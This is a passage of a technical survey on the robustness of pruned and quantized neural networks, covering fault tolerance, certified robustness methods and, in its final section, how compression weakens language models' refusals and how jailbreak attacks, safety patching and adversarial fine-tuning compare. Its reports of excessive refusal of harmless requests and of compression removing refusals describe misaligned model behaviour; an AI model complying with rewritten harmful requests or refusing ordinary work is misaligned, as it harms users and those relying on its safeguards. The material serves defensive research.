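*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, from August 2026, tested this on a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST. The network had ten epochs of ordinary training and five on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Magnitude pruning then removed 20% to 80% of the weights, and retraining restored the lost accuracy. The researchers simulated faults by setting randomly chosen surviving weights to zero, in steps of 10%. The table gives accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

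| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty | 80% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 60.5 ± 29.5 | 11.3 ± 0.2 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 71.1 ± 10.6 | 11.9 ± 1.1 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 81.1 ± 4.7 | 12.5 ± 2.0 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 79.0 ± 7.4 | 11.4 ± 0.1 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 54.8 ± 17.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

Without faults, pruning made little difference. With 80% of the remaining weights faulty, every network was close to chance. The middle column matters most, but its results vary too much between runs to support a firm conclusion. The unpruned network scored 5.7 points higher than the most heavily pruned one, with a 95% margin of error of more than 30 points. The paper accurately concludes that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults, but the experiment could have missed a very large effect.

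The paper also reports that adversarially trained networks lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than standard ones did, and the gap was clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. If this also happens in larger networks, adversarial fine-tuning could make a device more resistant to attacks but less tolerant of damage. The experiment used a very small network, simulated faults in software, and tested only one-step and PGD attacks.

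Testing each trained network on many random fault patterns would be an easy way to remove much of the uncertainty, because the results depend heavily on which weights fail. Trying a hundred patterns requires no further training. Fault rates that are realistic for the intended chip would also be more informative than 40% or 80%.

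## Proving a compressed network robust

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within the budget alters the network's correct answer. No attack can provide one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification program, or verifier, finds a certificate.

True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. The gap between the two consists of images that the attack couldn't break and the verifier couldn't prove safe. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), an adversarially trained seven-layer convolutional network had 41.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the verifier couldn't prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. A second network, trained to be easy to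 verify, had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range for each neuron's output instead of a single value. For example, a neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(2a - b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attacker can move $a$ anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and $b$ anywhere in [0.2, 0.4], the output is lowest at $2(0.4) - 0.4 = 0.4$ and highest at $2(0.6) - 0.2 = 1.0$. The range [0.4, 1.0] then becomes an input to the next layer. An image is certifiably robust if the correct class's score range lies entirely above the range of every other class.

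Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes little computation, but its ranges can be much too wide because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both output $a$, and $a$ has a range of width 0.2, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range of [−0.2, 0.2]. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so a failed proof doesn't mean the network is vulnerable.

A certificate for the dense model doesn't automatically cover the compressed one, because compression changes the weights that the proof relied on. If rounding may shift each weight in the example by up to 0.1, the lowest output is $1.9(0.4) - 1.1(0.4) = 0.32$ and the highest is $2.1(0.6) - 0.9(0.2) = 1.08$. Suppose this output is the correct class's score and a rival's score can't exceed 0.35. The proof works for the dense model, whose lowest score is 0.4, but fails for the compressed model, whose score could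 be as low as 0.32.

A robustness proof for the original network carries over to the compressed one if the proven margin is large enough. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that if pruning changes each class score by at most $\tau$ anywhere within the budget, a proven margin above $2\tau$ guarantees that both networks are robust on that image. In the example, rounding changes the score by at most $0.1(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.1$. If the same limit applies to the rival's score, a margin above 0.2 is enough. When the margin is too small, the verifier has to examine the compressed network itself, but it can reuse parts of the original network's proofs to save time, as *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does for pruned or quantized networks.

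### Why pruning can make proofs easier

Removing a weight removes its contribution to the width of the range. Without $b$, the example neuron computes $2a$, and its range narrows from [0.4, 1.0] to [0.8, 1.2]. The range has also moved, so the network's answer may change. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, proves that pruning alone can only tighten the certified bounds, but notes that later training can loosen them again. The title overstates the result if robustness also requires the answer to be correct.

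Pruning also helps with neurons whose input could be positive or negative. If a neuron's input stays between 0.4 and 1.0, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the verifier can treat the neuron as linear. If the input lies between −0.3 and 0.5, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to approximate it or examine the positive and negative cases separately. Splitting twenty unstable neurons this way can produce about a million combinations to check.

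Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested several pruning methods and proposed a penalty called NRSLoss that discourages unstable neurons:

$$-\tanh\left(1 + \frac{l\,u}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest inputs to the ReLU, and $\gamma$ is the channel's batch normalization scale. With $\gamma = 1$, a stable neuron with the range [0.5, 1.5] has a loss of −0.94, while an unstable one with the range [−2, 2] has a loss of almost +1. A large $\gamma$ weakens the penalty, which protects channels that matter to the network's accuracy.

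They pruned small seven-layer networks in 16 rounds, resetting the surviving weights to their initial values and retraining after each. The verifier had up to 300 seconds per image. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Training and pruning | Kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, dense | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 |
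| Adversarial, magnitude pruning with NRSLoss | 3% of weights | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% | 131 |
| Adversarial, channel pruning | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 |
| Certified, dense | 100% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 6.7 |
| Certified, magnitude pruning with NRSLoss | 21% of weights | 62.2% | – | 51.2% | 6.1 |

Certified training minimizes a loss based on the bounds instead of on attacks. In the adversarially trained networks, pruning raised certified accuracy by over 20 points but lowered accuracy under attack by more than 17. True robustness may well have fallen even though the verifier could prove more of it. The verifier used nearly the full time limit on most images for the dense network, so that network's certified accuracy of 1.5% is weak evidence of how robust it was.

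With certified training, pruning improved both clean and certified accuracy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues verified only 200 images, which gives a margin of error of about seven points for each network, and chose the best of 16 pruning levels using those same images. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) later applied NRSLoss to a stronger starting network, and certified accuracy at the same budget rose only from 61.26% to 61.88% with 70% of the weights removed.

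Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning after pruning always gave lower certified accuracy than resetting the weights and retraining. But they didn't reset the learning rate after each round of fine-tuning, which may have lowered the fine-tuned networks' accuracy, so fine-tuning might do better with a different schedule.

### Training for compression in advance

Xu and Singh's method, CACTUS, trains one network to keep its certified accuracy at several levels of compression. For each batch, it computes the loss for the full network and for a compressed version, then updates the shared weights using the average:

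$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{f\,\in\,\{\text{full},\ \text{compressed}\}} \Big[\lambda\, L_{\text{clean}}(f) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{cert}}(f)\Big]$$

The certified loss comes from SABR, an existing method that finds an adversarial image and applies interval bound propagation (IBP) to a small box around it. The small box keeps the computed ranges narrow but doesn't cover every allowed perturbation, so only the verifier's check after training can prove robustness.

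For pruning, the compressed version has 25% to 75% of its weights removed. For quantization, CACTUS searches for the shift in the weights, within a set limit, that raises the loss most. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the distance between levels, so if the limit is at least that large, the worst permitted shift is at least as harmful as rounding. However, the search is approximate, and the argument covers rounded weights but not rounded activations.

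Xu and Singh tested a seven-layer network on MNIST at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. The natural comparison is SABR training followed by compression and then verification. Each cell gives clean and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Compression | SABR, 2/255 | CACTUS, 2/255 | SABR, 8/255 | CACTUS, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.21% / 62.83% | 78.29% / 61.90% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 51.97% / 34.76% |
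| 70% pruned, single weights | 73.31% / 57.27% | 79.30% / 64.74% | 49.96% / 31.73% | 51.94% / 32.46% |
| 70% pruned, whole structures | 71.62% / 54.92% | 76.37% / 61.63% | 46.20% / 22.38% | 50.76% / 30.41% |
| 16-bit floating point | 67.18% / 31.25% | 74.65% / 58.27% | 45.35% / 12.11% | 48.16% / 31.89% |
| 8-bit integers | 68.28% / 17.86% | 71.24% / 58.33% | 42.18% / 1.12% | 49.38% / 28.81% |

The CACTUS networks in the last two rows used the quantization version of the training. Before rounding, they had 60.73% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 32.65% at 8/255.

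The gain is most convincing for structured pruning, where CACTUS had eight points more certified accuracy at 8/255. When single weights were pruned, its lead at the same budget was only 0.7 points, and the standard deviation over three runs was above one point for both methods. Random variation could easily explain that smaller lead, although Xu and Singh say it doesn't explain their improvements.

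The quantization results should be treated with more caution because the SABR networks were probably poorly quantized. Converting to 16-bit floating point changes a typical weight by at most about 0.05%, yet the SABR network at 8/255 lost seven points of clean accuracy. Nagel and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost only 0.1 points on ImageNet, even at 8 bits. The table therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of CACTUS over certifying a well-quantized network.

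CACTUS also takes longer to train. At 8/255, training took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantization, compared with 296 for SABR. The extra time is reasonable for someone who needs several sizes of the same network, because one training run covers them all. But anyone who already has a compressed network would have to start again from the dense one.

### Proofs for integer networks

In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) account for integer arithmetic when computing the bounds. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so they only need to round the two ends of each range. If the levels are 0.25 apart and the hardware rounds down, [0.4, 1.0] becomes [0.25, 1.0]. During training, the straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding.

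Their verifier repeats three steps:

1. Use the bounds to try to prove that the whole box of permitted inputs is safe.
2. If that fails, use PGD to search the box for an image that fools the network.
3. If that fails too, cut the box in two along its widest side and check each half.

An integer network has a finite number of possible inputs, so with unlimited time this always ends in a proof or a successful attack, but Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image. Against perturbations of up to four brightness steps, their 8-bit networks had 95.6% certified accuracy on MNIST and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 53% and 36% for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, 18.5% of images remained undecided, so true robust accuracy was between 59.8% and 78.3%. Most of the improvement came from training, since cutting up the boxes reduced the undecided share by less than one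 point.

The method did badly on CIFAR-10. Depending on the weight decay, the network had either 30.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at the same budget, or 83.1% clean and zero certified accuracy. The ranges often reached the limits of what the integers could represent, where clipping made the gradient zero. Xu and Singh's version did much better, with 56.9% certified accuracy at 2/255, so the original result may reflect that set-up more than 8-bit networks in general.

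A robustness proof must cover the arithmetic used on the device, even for a full-precision network. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior changes after deployment because of such differences, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the change. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

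### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without tracing ranges through its layers. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least $p$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with a straight-line length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover the usual per-pixel budget. It covers per-pixel changes of up to about 2.9/255.

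The program estimates $p$ from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Large radii need many samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.955 with 99% confidence, which limits the radius to 0.85 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard method takes about 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours.

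Ordinary predictions also take more computation, because the guarantee applies to a vote over many passes, not to a single pass. If compression cuts the computation per pass to a quarter and each vote uses 50 passes, every prediction takes 12.5 times as much computation as one pass of the dense model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the total for a prediction and a certificate from 2,000 passes to 51, but the vote still takes 50 of them. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits the average error over inputs instead of certifying each one.

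Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the dense model's certificate. They run both networks on the same noisy images and estimate an upper limit $\zeta$ on how often their answers differ. The compressed network's radius is then

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta)$$

With $\zeta = 0.01$, the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61. Estimating a probability near zero, such as $\zeta$, takes far fewer samples than estimating one near a half. The average $\zeta$ was 0.009 for an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91 for the first network, and 22.45 hours instead of 27.82 for the second.

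The speedup shrinks quickly as more weights are pruned. With 20% of the weights removed, the method ran 0.87 to 1.63 times as fast as certifying from scratch, so it was sometimes slower. With 90% removed, a network would probably differ too much from the dense model for the method to save time, especially after adversarial fine-tuning.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy under smoothing drops sharply if the network has not trained on noisy images. Fine-tuning after compression should therefore use the same noise as the certificate. The paper's method avoids this training and most of the passes through the network, and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. But it treats the network as nearly linear around each image, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

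For hardware without floating-point arithmetic, *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the Gaussian noise with a discrete version, so the whole procedure can run on integers.

### Certified accuracy next to accuracy under attack

These CIFAR-10 results all use a per-pixel budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
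|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained (Melis and colleagues, 2026) | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Dense, AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Dense, SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| CACTUS, 70% pruned, whole structures | 50.76% | – | 30.41% |
| CACTUS, 8 bits | 49.38% | – | 28.81% |
| ResNet-18, 90% of weights pruned with HARP | 83.38% | 45.40% | – |

AD-CERT, the 2026 method that produced the easily verified network, adds an IBP loss to distillation from a robust teacher. The teacher and student have the same architecture, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for a smaller student. SortNet gets higher certified accuracy from an unusual design in which no layer can enlarge a perturbation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls networks of this kind the unquestioned leaders at this budget.

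Training a network for provable robustness at 8/255 lowers its clean accuracy more than its accuracy under attack. The AD-CERT student's accuracy was 20 points below its teacher's on clean images, but only five points below under AutoAttack.

Proofs are much more practical for smaller perturbations. At 2/255, AD-CERT had 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. CACTUS with 70% of its individual weights removed had almost the same clean accuracy (79.30%) and 64.74% certified accuracy, so moderate pruning need not reduce provable robustness much when the network is trained for it.

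## Compressed language models: restoring refusals and resistance to attack

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker rewrites a request, or adds text to it, until the model complies. The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. Another language model usually judges the replies.

Text has no natural perturbation budget, because an attacker can replace every word and still ask for the same thing. General benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, take the place of clean accuracy, but they can miss wrongful refusals. Attack success rate doesn't reveal them either, since a model that refuses everything scores 0%. Wrongful refusals therefore need a separate test, such as XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that can sound dangerous.

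### What quantization does to refusals

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compressed three models with 13 billion parameters, using two common PTQ methods, GPTQ and AWQ. It scored eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and robustness to altered text, from 0 to 100. At 8 bits, no score fell by more than 3 points. At 4 bits, none of Llama 2 Chat's scores fell by more than 5 points, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ.

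At 3 bits, the GPTQ model lost about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on MMLU. It answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% at higher precision, apparently because it no longer followed the instruction to avoid toxic content. AWQ's largest loss at 3 bits was about 10 points.

Later tests on smaller models are less reassuring than these results, which made 4-bit quantization look safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate for any model. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

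| Format | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 to 4 bits | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 points |

By a second measure, GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate by 68 points, while the model's text-quality score rose by 8 points. Checking only text quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

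Quantization can also make a model more cautious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 harmful requests written to get around refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits, but only in a test that bypasses the model's usual opening refusal. A third model showed no significant change, and neither did any 8-bit version.

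Kaya then made random changes to the weights, as large as those from 4-bit rounding. Some of these changes shifted compliance by several points, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the shift, and halving the error roughly halved it. The shift therefore depends on the exact rounding error, which differs between methods even at the same bit width, so each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original. The 4-bit llama.cpp versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B showed no shift, which fits Kadadekar's results for GGUF.

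Incoherent replies can distort that comparison. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 56.7% of harmful requests before quantization and 77.6% at 4 bits. But 42% of the 4-bit model's replies were highly repetitive, so at least about a fifth of its replies were both repetitive and counted as harmful. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be a general breakdown of the model. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding and fell to 11.0% with AWQ. Neither change is convincing, because the margin of error with 300 requests is five to six points.

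### What pruning does

Pruning seems to do more harm than quantization at a similar size. When Hong and colleagues (2024) removed two of every four neighboring weights, the models lost over 5 points on at least three of the measures. *LLMCBench* (2024) gives quantized models relative trustworthiness scores above 95. Pruned models score below 95, and below 90 when the method removes individual weights.

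One exception is a study by Hasan and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, in which pruning made chat models more resistant to attack without any fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues saw a similar gain in some of their own tests of Llama 2 Chat, but it was not consistent across models.

In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that pruning methods remove weights that matter for refusals because those weights contribute little to ordinary text. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. For quantization, Kadadekar found 1.39 times as much rounding error in neurons associated with safety as in others, but this did not predict which models would lose their refusals.

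### Safety patching with Q-resafe

Safety patching fine-tunes the compressed model on examples of good replies, including refusals. It doesn't search for worst-case inputs.

For quantized models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, use the original model as the source of good replies:

1. Give each prompt to both models. Label the original's reply $y_w$ as preferred and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as dispreferred.
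2. Score each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, and select the highest-scoring 60%. Repeat the selection every 1,000 updates, because the important weights change.
3. Update only the selected weights, using a loss that favors the preferred replies, and round the changes to the model's low-precision format.

The loss is direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

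Here $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the probability of a reply before patching, $\pi_Q$ is its current probability, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If patching doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$.

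The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. These are the rates after quantization. LLM-QAT is a form of quantization-aware training, and QLoRA trains small added matrices on top of a quantized model:

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
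| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

QLoRA's rate is almost the same at 8 and 4 bits, so its fine-tuning on harmless conversations probably caused most of the damage. Standard fine-tuning erased the robustness of image classifiers in a similar way. But AWQ involves no fine-tuning, and its 10.5% rate at 8 bits is hard to reconcile with the other studies, which found almost no effect at that precision.

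Q-resafe works well down to 4 bits, even though its prompts in this test were harmless. PwoA, the pruning method that copies a robust teacher's answers, likewise works with ordinary images.

The choice of loss matters more than the selection of weights. On the 4-bit QLoRA model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning left harmful compliance at 26.9%, while plain DPO and Q-resafe both reduced it to 2.4%. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours and plain DPO 3.8. Chen and colleagues select weights partly to protect the model's general quality, but in their comparison, updating every weight gave a slightly better conversation score (7.3 against 7.1). Updating only the top 20% of weights left harmful compliance at 13.9%.

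A version tested for AWQ skips fine-tuning, keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. If it also selects 60% of the weights, it averages 11.2 bits per weight, which gives up most of the memory saving.

These results show that patching can restore refusals. They provide little evidence about resistance to attack, because most of the tests used direct requests for harmful content. The quality benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, are also not designed to detect wrongful refusals.

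### Adversarial fine-tuning on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial fine-tuning requires worst-case inputs, which take a lot of computation to find in text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the search can't follow a gradient smoothly from one token to another and has to test many candidates.

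*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. The budget caps the length of the change to each token's embedding, typically at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, but they are needed only during training.

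The method, called CAT, minimizes

$$-\log f(y\,|\,x+\delta) \;+\; \log f(\hat{y}\,|\,x+\delta) \;-\; \log f(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\hat{y}$ a harmful reply. The attack chooses the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first term then makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term trains on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

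Each perturbation takes ten forward and ten backward passes. R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text, needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes per example, about 128 times as many in total. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes over a whole training run.

The perturbations are essential, since fine-tuning on the same data without them did not improve robustness in a test with a related loss. But robustness to perturbed embeddings only partly carries over to real text. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut the success rate of one text attack from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it cut the success rate of another only from 90% to 77.5%.

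*MixAT* (2025) tries to close this gap by perturbing the embeddings of reworded requests as well as the original ones. It also reports how often at least one of several attacks succeeds on a request, a stricter measure than the success rate of any single attack. These are results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests:

| Training | Most successful single attack | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
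|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% |
| CAT | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% |

MMLU scores hardly change, but the CAT model refuses about half of the harmless requests. MixAT generally causes fewer of these refusals, but Llama3-8B trained with it answered only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 98% before training. That many refusals would probably be unacceptable in a general-purpose assistant.

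As with images, the attacks have to target the current model. In the MixAT experiments, generating all the attacks in advance on the original model roughly doubled the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B.

### Whether it works after compression

There is very little evidence on how much safety adversarial fine-tuning restores to compressed language models. Xhonneux and colleagues used 4-bit models in all their training runs, and *MixAT* did so by default. In both cases, adversarial fine-tuning came after quantization and made the models more resistant to attack. But both quantized the models to save memory during training and did not measure how much safety quantization had removed, so their results can't show how much the fine-tuning restored.

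The closest experiment compares different orders of work for MixAT on Zephyr-7B:

| Training | Testing | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Full precision | 4 bits | 15.0% | 55.2% |
| Full precision | Full precision | 22.5% | 54.8% |

Rounding the adversarially trained model did not undo its robustness, and training in 4-bit form gave the same attack success rate. However, 15.0% and 22.5% differ by only three requests out of 40. The apparent advantage in answering harmless requests is also uncertain, because the share answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% across three training runs with different random seeds.

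With CAT, training in 4-bit form seemed to protect better against attacks than rounding afterward (at least one attack succeeded in 67.5% of cases, compared with 87.5%). But three rounds of attacks on a single CAT model had success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, so this gap could also be chance.

None of these studies tests adversarial fine-tuning on pruned language models. A proper test would measure attack success and wrongful refusals before compression, after it and after fine-tuning. It would also compare perturbed embeddings with plain safety patching on the same data. Testing would be the main expense. A MixAT training run on a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $11, but *MixAT* estimates that its most compute-intensive attack would take six days on one Nvidia A100 for 240 requests.

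### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

The success rate of a fixed set of attacks is a lower bound on what an attacker who adapts to the model can achieve. In *MixAT*'s tests, prompts generated by one attack against the undefended Zephyr-7B succeeded in 15% of attempts against a CAT model. When the same attack targeted the CAT model directly, it succeeded in 55%. Testing a newly compressed model with old attack prompts can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

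Measured robustness also depends on which harmful requests are used. One attack on R2D2 succeeded for 7.5% of the usual 40 requests but for 87.5% of 40 requests from another dataset. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had partly learned to react to how its training requests were phrased, and so refused even "Tell me a story".

Most tests also count only one reply per prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *MixAT*'s tests with ten replies per prompt, more random sampling barely changed the attacks' average success rate but made it more likely that at least one of the ten replies was harmful.
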